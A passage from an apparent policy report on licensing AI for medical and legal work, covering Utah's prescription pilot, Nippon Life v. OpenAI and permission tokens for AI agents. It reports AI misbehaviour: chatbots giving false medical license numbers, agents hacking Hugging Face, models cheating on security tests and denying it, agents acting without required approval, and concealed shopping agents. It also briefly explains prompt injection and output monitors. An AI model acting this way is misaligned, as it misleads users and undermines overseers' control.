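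Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. That might help patients, but the state should then restart the count of reviewed cases, because doctors would have reviewed the first ones under the old settings.

### Doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its main medical argument was that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that check could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

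The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by acting outside a public meeting. Alan Smith, who heads the board, told the Associated Press that the message to its members had been "no, you don't have a say in it". The program's own oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors.

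The promise that a doctor will approve every renewal applies only to phase one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, focused on the later period, when human review becomes occasional. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Mello worries most that the program will keep growing once people have accepted it. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, after it has shown that the system is safe. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, and the state had asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

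The board now has more influence than it did in January, though it still can't veto a proposal. Under the procedure in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, independent clinicians review each proposal, and then the AI office discusses it with a working group from the board.

The program's benefits are as uncertain as its risks. The AI office estimates that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost. Easier renewals could do a lot of good. But three months into the program, the office had only anecdotes, such as reports that patients liked being able to use the service at night and in several languages. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

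### A company, a function, a practitioner or a product

Reformers disagree about what to license. The Cicero Institute proposes licensing the company that operates the service. Its bill calls this company an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", a new kind of health care provider alongside doctors and nurses. The institute argues that patients would then know who was accountable and insurers would have someone to pay. The company would also still exist after it replaced the model. The main weakness is that one company may run both good and bad services, so the approach depends on the limits attached to the company's license.

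In October 2026, the American Medical Association, the country's largest organization of physicians, published a governance framework that would instead authorize a defined function of a system. Renewing a blood pressure drug and changing its dose could then need separate permissions, even if the same software did both. This is close to the list of tasks that defines a patent agent's work. The approach is precise, but a patient may raise problems outside the authorized function. Someone who wants a refill may mention chest pain, and the system has to respond sensibly to that too.

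Bressman and his colleagues proposed in November 2025 that a licensing board should oversee the AI as a digital practitioner. Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks an AI system should meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who train for years before they practice alone. TechTarget quotes his argument that medicine standardized training "to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners". Utah has put a similar idea to its medical board as one of four possible long-term models. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules as it does for people. (The other three models are working under a physician's oversight, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring over the life of the system.)

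Treating AI as a practitioner gives doctors a familiar way to judge it, but a licensing board would have less power over an AI than over a doctor, because the AI has no career to lose and no settled identity.

In September 2026 Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, set out principles that treat clinical AI as a commercial product with controlled conditions of use. Regulators already handle some medicines this way, for example by letting only certain hospitals give them, and they know how to test a product and take it off the market. But conditions of use usually assume that a clinician will follow them, and a fully autonomous service has no clinician.

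Suppose Doctronic wanted to add GLP-1 injections. Under a company license, it would ask the state to accept a wider intended use. If its permission covered a function, it would need a new permission. A licensing board would ask whether the digital practitioner was competent with these drugs, and a product regulator would ask for evidence supporting the new use. All four approaches could require the same tests, but different people would judge the results.

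A company and a function seem the easiest to combine. The function sets the limits, and the company can be fined or sued. Utah's agreement already works roughly like this, since it binds Doctronic and permits only the renewal of prescriptions for listed drugs.

### Who can move the boundary

The Cicero Institute worries that doctors would use a licensing system to keep out competition. Its bill would give the state's licensing director an advisory board of nine people, whom the governor could appoint and remove at will. Four would be health professionals, one would represent the public and four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. The director would make the decisions, but any general rule that materially restricted what AI services may do, or created a new material barrier to entry, would need a two-thirds vote of the board.

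A rule restricting the permissions would need six votes, two-thirds of the nine members, so any four members could block it and an absence would count against it. The four health professionals and the public member together would be one vote short. The director would also have to produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no milder rule would deal with it. A rule widening the permissions would not need the two-thirds vote. The director could restrict a single company's license without that vote, but would have to give written reasons.

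The fear of professional self-interest is reasonable. Washington's lawyers helped end the state's license for legal technicians, and Tennessee's alarm installers used their own license against a programmer. But AI companies also have interests, and may have more money to pursue them. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for board members, so unless a state's general ethics law prevented it, a governor could fill the four expert seats with people with a stake in those companies. A fairer rule would require the same majority and the same quality of evidence to widen a scope as to narrow it.

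The burden of proof matters because early data are rarely conclusive. A clean record of 250 cases shows neither that a service is safe nor that it is dangerous. Under the bill, AI services within its scope are "presumed authorized" unless someone identifies a specific risk supported by data. An operator would still need a license to start. After that, a regulator who suspected a rare but serious problem might have to wait until patients were injured before adopting a general rule.

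The bill would also give the director 30 days to check whether an application was complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if an ethics committee had to review the research plan. If the director missed the deadline, the applicant would automatically get a provisional license, which would last until the decision, but no longer than 90 days. The applicant would only have to swear that it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting.

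Deadlines address a real problem. When the federal program for immigration representatives lost its staff, even good applicants could not get approval. Under the institute's solution, though, a state that cut its licensing staff could end up admitting AI services nobody had examined. A false oath would be perjury, but an honest company can be wrong about whether its AI agent is safe. The bill could instead let applicants ask a court to order a decision.

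States could also lose control to one another. If a company held an unrestricted authorization for similar services in one state, other states would have to license it, normally without a provisional period, unless they found a problem such as materially weaker patient protection in the first state. Companies would therefore have a reason to start where approval was easiest. Within each state, the medical board could not restrict the lawful use of a licensed AI service.

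Doctors in Utah have about as little control, although the state has no such law. The AI office can narrow or end a pilot by itself, and it responded to the doctors' complaints about particular drugs. But the office also invited the companies in, so it has some stake in their success. Its heads deny any interest beyond finding the best policy.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026) argues that licensing is better than the alternative, because consumer health apps already reach patients with no oversight and a license would bring them under the state's control. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the bill exempts most services that only inform or advise, which is what many of these apps do.

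A bill in the Iowa Legislature uses the institute's term for a licensed AI company and defines advisory AI much as the institute does. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that lawmakers in Idaho and other states had also introduced bills to license AI medical services. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts model laws with state legislators, posted a draft of the *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to debate. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, have programs that waive existing rules.

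Companies can expand before states agree on what to authorize, and federal law is also unsettled. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots.

A more general objection to licensing AI is that it favors large companies. The Cicero bill requires malpractice insurance, a medical director, annual performance reports and a bond of at least $50,000. A national company could easily afford these, but a rural clinic that had built a tool for its own patients might not be able to. A state could reduce the problem by charging according to the number of patients, though the clinic would still need enough cases to show that its tool was safe.

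## How the law treats AI that does licensed work without a license

An operator has reason to seek a narrow license for its AI agent only if the work is forbidden without one. The rule is clear for patent applications, because the patent office terminates applications that unregistered people file for others. It is much less clear whether the law stops a chatbot from advising a tenant about her deposit. Legislatures wrote the rules on unauthorized practice for people and companies, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to AI.

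### Information for everyone, advice for one person

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois required a license. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a legal paper because an unlicensed representative had signed it, and explained that the licensing law protected clients from unskilled "pretenders". When companies later began doing legal work, Illinois passed a separate ban for them.

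These laws generally leave people free to publish legal information, but difficulties start when someone applies the law to one person's situation. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how a nonlawyer was convicted in 1967 for publishing a best-selling book on estate planning, and how a higher court overturned the conviction on free speech grounds. The book, Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, contained forms for readers to fill in, but Dacey never met those readers or discussed their estates with them.

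An ethics committee of the Illinois bar drew a similar distinction for company paperwork. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, a nonlawyer may complete and file the state's official forms herself, but the committee treated advising her on how to complete them as unauthorized practice.

Older legal software was something between a book and an adviser. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal forms, was practicing law without a license. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer. An appeals court then threw out the ruling.

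A chatbot can go from giving legal information to giving legal advice within one conversation. Forrest and Caravello give an example in *Containment and Counsel*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss. A tenant asks a chatbot whether she can get her security deposit back. The chatbot might start with general information about deposits in her state, then tell her that she has a good chance of winning on the facts she has given, and offer to write the claim. The general information is much like a page from Dacey's book, but the prediction and the draft are work a lawyer would charge her for.

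Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the unlicensed practice of law by chatbots as a product design problem that neither accuracy nor a disclaimer can solve. A developer could build a safer chatbot that never applied the law to a user's own facts. It would be much less useful, because most people with a legal problem want to know how the law applies to their situation.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

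A case in federal court in Chicago may show whether such conversations count as practicing law. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed a complaint against OpenAI, which develops and operates ChatGPT.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. Nippon stopped paying her in 2021. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. She gave up all claims related to the policy, and the court dismissed her case permanently. A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on mistakes. He answered that the case could not be reopened.

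Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's answer to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The judge refused because second thoughts about a settlement were not a valid reason to reopen the case. By then she had started a second lawsuit against other companies, and she later added Nippon to it. In that case alone, Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts without proof. One filing cited a court decision that Nippon could not find. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the decision, the chatbot supplied a summary.

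Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

Illinois has two laws that might apply:

| | Attorney Act | Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act |
|---|---|---|
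| Did Nippon use it? | Yes | No |
| Who is restricted | Any "person" without a law license | Corporations |
| What is banned | Practicing law, charging for legal services or offering them to the public | Practicing law or providing legal services or advice |
| Consequences | Contempt of court, court orders, a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and actual damages | A fine of up to $500 |

Kalish considers the corporate law, the *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2005), the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives customers legal advice. Nippon may have preferred the Attorney Act (Illinois General Assembly) because it provides for damages. The corporate law also exempts nonprofits, which might have protected the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two defendants.

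But Nippon's choice gave OpenAI an argument about the word "person". In its motion to dismiss, quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no "degree of legal knowledge or skill". The personhood argument would be stronger if Nippon had sued ChatGPT, but it sued OpenAI, and Illinois's general rules for interpreting statutes allow "person" to include a company. However, the complaint adds to the confusion by alleging that ChatGPT practiced law and that OpenAI is therefore guilty. As for skill, Nippon points out that ChatGPT passed the bar examination.

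OpenAI's better argument is that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. If her arguments were bad, the judge in her case could reject them, as he did. Kalish notes, however, that the exception for people who represent themselves does not extend to their helpers. If an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help, he thinks, the violation would be obvious. The court may therefore have to decide whether ChatGPT is more like Dacey's book or the friend. It resembles the book in that OpenAI offers it to everyone and no person at the company wrote to Dela Torre, but like the friend, it can read a lawyer's letter and draft a motion in response.

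OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon attributes to it. Nippon has replied by citing OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. In that report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. This dispute matters more for the claims about the contract and the court process than for the license claim, because the Attorney Act's text does not mention intent.

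Another difficulty for Nippon is that licensing laws mainly protect clients, and Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent. Dela Torre herself has called ChatGPT a tool designed for people like her.

In July 2026, Forrest and Caravello reported that OpenAI's motion was on hold while the court considered a request to reassign the case. When Kalish published his analysis on October 9, the case was still pending and the court had not decided whether ChatGPT practiced law.

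### Chatbots with medical license numbers

Pennsylvania has sued over something easier to prove, a chatbot's false claim to hold a license. In May 2026 the state sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, after a task force spent months looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. A central part of the state's case is that a character gave out a false Pennsylvania medical license number.

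The news organization Spotlight PA then repeated the state's experiment on other sites. A reporter chose or created doctor characters, described hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, reports that characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false license numbers. The Replika character at first told the reporter to see a health care provider, but gave a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

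Falsely claiming a license and doing licensed work without one are separate offenses, so a company can stop the first and still commit the second. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" told the reporter that depression could explain the symptoms. If Talkie removed the character's title and had it disclose that it has no license, users would no longer be misled about its credentials, but it might still be practicing medicine. The law makes the same distinction for people. Sperry won the right to prepare patent applications in Florida, but he still could not call himself a "patent attorney" there.

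False claims of a license are easier for regulators to police, because the state can check a license number against its own register without deciding where information ends and advice begins. But a rule against false claims alone would not regulate the quality of the advice, and some users would rely on a confident diagnosis even without a license number.

New York lawmakers have considered both approaches. Forrest and Caravello explain that the bill S.7263A would originally have banned chatbots from giving substantive professional advice. After an amendment in May 2026, it would instead stop companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be a crime for a person, and require them to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so an opponent such as Nippon could not sue under it.

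If states regulate only impersonation, and courts decide that older laws do not apply to chatbots, AI systems will be free to give legal advice without a license. A narrow AI license would then be more like a software vendor's certificate. It might help a careful operator attract customers, but competitors could offer the same advice without it.

### Ways to use AI lawfully now

The safest way to use AI for legal work is through a lawyer who takes responsibility for the result. Even Illinois's corporate law lets a company supply a lawyer with information and clerical help if the lawyer keeps "full professional and direct responsibility" to clients. Forrest and Caravello think that knowing how to use AI may eventually become part of a lawyer's duty of competence. They are less sure about "AI-native" law firms, some of which review contracts for a fixed price, because it is unclear how much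 of the work a human does.

Making a lawyer responsible for a document does not guarantee that the lawyer checks it. Brown (2026), in *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, cites researcher Damien Charlotin's count of more than 400 cases in which American legal professionals submitted material that AI had made up. One lawyer's brief contained 21 fictional citations and other errors. These people already held the full license, so an AI agent's operator could not make its service safe just by hiring a lawyer to sign the papers.

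If OpenAI is right about Dela Torre, people may also use AI in their own cases. That permission is less secure than it looks, because Nippon says OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. OpenAI now defends ChatGPT in court, however, as improving access to justice.

A few states have experimented with new kinds of legal services. In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox", a trial program in which approved companies can offer services that the usual rules forbid, but must report data on how clients fare. The program sorted proposals by risk and put software that worked without a lawyer in the highest-risk class. The sandbox is an obvious place to test an AI agent, because a company gets permission for the service it describes and the court can watch the results before changing the rules for everyone.

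In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm built around AI, to help small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts. For claims of up to £10,000, its system can write to the debtor, prepare the court claim and guide the business through the small claims process up to trial.

The regulator described several limits when it announced the authorization. The system takes no step until the client approves it, and it may not propose case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for language models. That restriction would prevent invented precedents like the one in Dela Torre's filing. Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, planned to check all of the system's output at first and only samples later, much as Doctronic's doctors do with prescriptions in Utah. A client's approval is a weaker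 check than Young's, because a shopkeeper can confirm that an invoice is unpaid but may not notice a legal mistake in the claim.

Garfield.Law's authorization belongs to the firm. Named solicitors answer for what the system produces, and clients have the same insurance protection as at any other regulated firm. This arrangement avoids the question of whether an AI system can hold a license and fits within rules written for human lawyers.

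The English rules also leave more legal work open to the unlicensed than Illinois's do. They reserve a short list of activities, including conducting litigation, but anyone may give ordinary legal advice. A chatbot in England that told a shopkeeper whether a customer owed her money would therefore need no authorization to give that advice. Illinois's courts have defined the practice of law to include "all advice to clients" on legal matters, so a narrow license there would have to cover advice as well as court papers.

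### Would a license widen access to legal help?

People without lawyers are already using AI on a large scale. Brown describes a study by two doctoral students from MIT and the University of Southern California, who examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. Among cases not brought by prisoners, the share in which people represented themselves rose from an average of 11 percent to nearly 17 percent in 2025. The volume of motions, briefs and other papers filed during cases was 158 percent higher than before AI. According to Forrest and Caravello, the share of complaints by self-represented people that showed signs of AI writing rose from almost nothing in 2019 to more than 18 percent in 2026.

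AI probably explains only part of the increase in self-representation. If 18 percent of the self-represented cases in 2025 had AI-written complaints, those cases would make up about 3 percent of all cases. Without them, the self-represented share would still be about 14 percent. This calculation is rough, because it combines figures from different years and detection software makes mistakes. It also leaves out people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

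The figures also do not show whether the new cases have merit. Some of these people may have valid claims that they could not have afforded to bring before. Others may resemble Dela Torre. One federal judge called the flood of AI-written filings "an existential threat to the federal courts". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) discusses the cost to the other side, which has to answer each filing. To find out whether AI has improved access to justice, researchers would have to compare how often similar people win with and without AI.

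A narrow license could give people better help than they get now. A licensed AI agent might file papers for a tenant and negotiate with her landlord, and its operator would have to test it and carry insurance. If the AI agent invented a precedent, the regulator could restrict its license. Clients might also get more confidentiality. Brown reports that a federal judge in New York let prosecutors see documents that a criminal defendant had created with AI for his defense. Clients of a licensed AI agent could argue for a privilege like the one patent agents' clients have, though a court or legislature would have to accept it.

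A license would be worth having only if the state enforced its ban on unlicensed practice, and enforcement could take away free help. If Nippon got the order it wants, OpenAI might comply by making ChatGPT refuse legal questions from anyone in Illinois. A tenant who now gets a free answer would have to find a licensed service or do without. As in medicine, the cost of tests and insurance could also keep out small developers. Narrow licenses for paralegals have so far done little for tenants and debtors who cannot pay. AI should be cheaper, as Garfield.Law's prices suggest (its simplest reminder letter cost £2 at launch), but a license that let a few companies charge more would erase some of that advantage.

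The patent office's rules suggest a compromise, because they require only people who represent others to register. A state could let people ask any chatbot about their own cases, ban false claims to hold a license, and require a license for an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. That requirement would be hard to enforce against an agent that logged in to a court's filing system with a tenant's password, because the court might see only the tenant's name.

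This compromise would not have stopped Dela Torre, who represented herself and filed her own motions. Judges can already fine people for abusive filings or make them ask permission before filing more. They may have to do so more often now that a motion takes minutes to write.

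## Turning a legal scope into limits that software enforces

When a client asks a patent agent for something outside her license, she has to recognize this and decline. Her training helps her recognize such requests, and the fear of losing her registration gives her a reason to decline them. An AI agent has no registration to lose, but it can only open a file or send a letter through other software, which can block the action. A regulator could therefore write part of a license as technical permissions. This works well for files, filings and payments, but badly for advice.

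### From a password to an access token

An AI agent that logs in with a client's password can do everything the client can do, and the service may not be able to tell them apart. An access token avoids both problems. It is a string of characters that an online service issues to a program once the account's owner agrees, and the program sends it with every request. Each token has scopes, which are the actions it allows, so a token might let an agent read files but not delete them. These scopes are much cruder than a license's scope of practice. Tokens usually expire, and the owner can cancel one without changing her password.

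A token can stop an AI agent because the model at its center produces only text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the program around the model, called a harness, which turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

Suppose the engineer with the quieter pump keeps her drawings in an online storage service and hires a patent firm that uses an AI agent. Her permission, and a later refusal, would go like this:

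1. The firm's software sends her to the storage service's own login page and asks to read the pump folder for eight hours.
2. She logs in there and agrees. The firm never gets her password.
3. The storage service issues a token that covers reading, this one folder and these eight hours.
4. The AI agent reads the drawings. It finds an outdated one and writes a request to delete it.
5. The harness attaches the token and passes the request to the storage service.
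6. The service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers this folder and this action. It does not cover deletion, so the service returns an error and keeps the drawing.
7. The AI agent receives the error and can tell the engineer about the outdated drawing instead.

The service would refuse to delete the drawing whatever caused the request. The model might have misread its instructions, or somebody might have hidden a false instruction in one of the documents, which is called prompt injection.

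The firm can add other limits. With an approval step, the harness holds a request until a person confirms it, which is how software puts an autonomy level into practice. A spending limit might let the AI agent pay a routine fee but not a large one. A log records every request, including refused ones, and the firm should keep it where the AI agent cannot change it. The AI agent's own account is a poor substitute for this log. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

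### An AI agent that answers rejections

Say the examiner has rejected the engineer's main claim because an earlier patent describes a pump with a similar rubber mount. The firm's AI agent will prepare the reply, and a patent agent at the firm is responsible for the case. The firm might set these permissions:

| | What the AI agent may do | What enforces the limit | The patent practitioner's part |
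|---|---|---|---|
| Read | This application's file, the rejection and published patents | A read-only token for one application | None |
| Draft | New claims, arguments and letters | A token that can save only to a drafts folder | Reviews every claim and argument |
| Send to the client | Questions about the pump and news of progress | A token for one address | Approves anything that gives advice |
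| Send to the patent office | The approved reply | A filing program that rejects any other file | Approves and signs the reply |
| Never | Open other clients' files, sign for a practitioner or abandon the application | No token covers these actions | Does them herself when needed |
| Never | Say whether a product infringes a patent | Written instructions to the model | Sends the client to a lawyer, unless she is one |

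The AI agent compares the claim with the earlier patent and finds that the earlier mount is solid, while the engineer's is hollow. It drafts a new claim limited to hollow mounts. This claim would not cover a pump with solid mounts, so the AI agent writes to the engineer to ask whether she plans to sell one, and she replies that she does not.

The patent agent then checks the draft. She has to decide whether using the word "hollow" would concede more than the examiner requires, and no automatic test can settle that. A programmer can run code to see whether it fails, but as Reid and colleagues point out, checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

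When she approves the reply, the software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The filing program accepts only a file with that fingerprint, so the AI agent cannot change the argument after her review. She must also approve the reply through an account that the AI agent can't reach. Otherwise the firm would repeat the mistake in Jie Yang's case, where someone else used Yang's account to file papers under Yang's signature.

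For these steps, the AI agent is under tighter control than a human assistant would be. A tired assistant might open the wrong client's file or send a draft too early. The AI agent can't do either, because it has no token for the other client's file and the filing program has no fingerprint for an unapproved draft.

### A question in passing

In her answer about the mounts, the engineer adds that a rival has just launched a pump with the same hollow mount, and asks whether it will infringe her patent once she gets it. The patent agent isn't allowed to answer, because her registration as an agent doesn't cover infringement opinions, and the firm's instructions set the same limit for the AI agent. The AI agent should say that it can't advise on this, suggest a lawyer, and tell the patent agent about the question.

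But no token stops the AI agent from answering. It has the claims because it is amending them, it has the engineer's description of the rival's pump, and it can write to her because it needed to ask about the mounts. If it replies that the rival's pump has every feature in the claim and would therefore infringe, the mail program checks the token, confirms that the sender and address are allowed, and delivers the message. The firm could not have prevented this by withholding a permission, since the agent needed every permission it had to respond to the rejection.

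The forbidden work is also much like the permitted work. The AI agent answered the examiner by comparing a claim with another pump, feature by feature. It might even have a proper reason to compare the claim with the rival's pump, because applicants may word their claims to cover a competitor's product. A patent agent's authority depends on whether a service is reasonably necessary and incident to the application, which in turn depends on why the client wants the comparison. A token specifies data and actions, but not the client's purpose.

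The firm could limit the AI agent to a menu of standard messages. That would block the infringement opinion, but probably also the question about solid mounts. Utah's paralegal practitioners have had similar trouble with standard forms. Alternatively, the patent agent could approve every message, which works as long as she reads them carefully.

To reduce the patent agent's reading, a second model could check outgoing messages and hold back any that look like forbidden advice. Suppose 10 messages in 1,000 contain forbidden advice, and the model catches 90 percent of those but wrongly holds 5 percent of the permitted ones. It would hold about 59 messages, 9 of them forbidden, and let one forbidden message through. The patent agent would then read about 59 messages instead of 1,000. These error rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure its own. Some messages would also be hard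 for anyone to classify. If the AI agent wrote that the rival's mount "is hollow too, so you may want to see a litigator soon", it would have implied an opinion on infringement without stating one.

### Two studies of permission systems

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let individual users set permissions for AI agents. Its three main criteria are that a system should ask little of its users, state its rules formally so that they have an exact meaning, and enforce them without relying on a model's judgment, so that the same request always gets the same answer.

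Of the 21 systems surveyed, twelve reduced the work for users, eleven had formal rules, and twelve had predictable enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. Nobody had proved that the enforcement software worked correctly, and only six systems clearly let users change or cancel a permission later. The survey compares designs and gives no error rates, so it cannot show which system would best protect a patent firm's clients.

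Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026. Most relied on asking the user for approval, but people who get too many requests tend to grant more than they should. The products also did not always ask. With Claude set to "Needs approval", they saw it create an email draft without approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so elsewhere. These products may have changed since, but a patent firm should test whether its approval step actually stops a letter, rather than trust the setting's name.

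*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reports error rates for a system that sets new permissions for every task. A fixed ceiling limits which permissions each department's AI agents may ever use. A model then reads the task description and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. A few rules then remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both.

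Noyan trained a small model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100, with 15 possible permissions. Compared with giving every AI agent all 15, the department ceilings cut risk-weighted exposure by 28 percent. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84 percent, and the rules added nothing. A high score alone doesn't show that the system chose the right permissions, because the measure also counts needed permissions that were wrongly withheld, and a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent.

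The errors say more about whether a firm could use the system. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, in the same role:

| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that got a permission they did not need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks that lacked a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lack a permission they need, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that are correct, should be at least 90 percent. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. These rates are rough because the test had only 100 tasks, and the true rate for the reported 23 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 32 percent. All the tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show what would happen if somebody wrote a task description to trick the model into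 granting too much.

The rules may still be useful as a backup. Noyan calculated that if an attacker got past the model and only the department ceilings remained, the rules would reduce the exposure in three of the six departments by 12 to 14 percent. They would also block between 6 and 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an AI agent tries to use a forbidden combination, not before it starts work.

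Permissions for an AI agent can be set for each task, which is an advantage over a human license. A patent agent's registration covers every patent application she handles, because relicensing her for each task would be impractical. An AI agent could receive permissions for a single reply and lose them after filing it.

Still, Noyan's design would not have caught the engineer's question about her rival, because the system would set permissions at the start, from a task such as "answer the rejection", and she asked her question later. Noyan also found that three permissions caused more than half of the unnecessary grants, and that database access caused the most. That permission covers both harmless and dangerous uses, so Noyan proposes splitting it by how sensitive the data is. The firm can't easily split "write to the client" this way, because a question about mounts and an infringement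 opinion may go to the same person, about the same application, and differ only in meaning.

### The $24 million book

Deven Desai, a professor of business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), they argue that software can control an AI agent in ways that are arguably stronger than the law's control over a person. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, a representative who exceeds her authority may lose her pay or have to honor the deal herself. These penalties don't deter software. But an AI agent must deal with other companies' computers, which can require proof of identity and reject its requests.

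Their example is a historian who asks an AI agent to buy references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (A real book about flies reached that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent places the order, but the card company declines it because the price exceeds the historian's credit limit. A human assistant might have signed a contract that the parties then had to fight over in court.

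Desai and Riedl's argument holds for most of the patent firm's table. The filing program rejects an unapproved reply just as the card company declines the book purchase. But the argument fails for infringement advice. The card company has a number to check and its own reason to refuse, since it might not be repaid. The infringement opinion goes to the engineer, who wants it, even though she is the person the license is supposed to protect.

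To prevent harmful text, Desai and Riedl rely mainly on alignment training, in which developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Such a model will probably refuse to plan a bomb threat. But a helpful model would try to give an infringement opinion, and even an honest, correct opinion would be unauthorized practice. The definition of harmlessness they use calls for care with "consequential advice", so a well-trained model might suggest a lawyer, but it might give the opinion first.

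A deeper problem with the comparison to agency law is that a client can't extend a license. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, connect alignment with implied authority, the principle that a representative may do what she reasonably believes her client wants when the instructions are incomplete. For example, an assistant who has to get an urgent document to another city by morning may choose an expensive courier. But the engineer plainly wants the infringement opinion and could even authorize it in writing, and the AI agent's license still wouldn't cover it. Riedl and Desai would add duties of loyalty and disclosure to alignment training. Loyalty would matter if the operator earned commissions from a litigation firm and the AI agent steered the engineer toward a lawsuit, but it would not define the limits of the AI agent's license.

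Other companies, too, can refuse AI agents only when they recognize them. Desai and Riedl mention that the AI company Perplexity had been concealing its agents' shopping on Amazon. Amazon had to go to court to keep the agents out, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop them from shopping there.

### How often AI agents overstep

Tokens can't block forbidden advice, so a regulator would have to rely partly on the model's training and instructions. Recent tests give some idea of how well AI agents stay within limits that software does not fully enforce.

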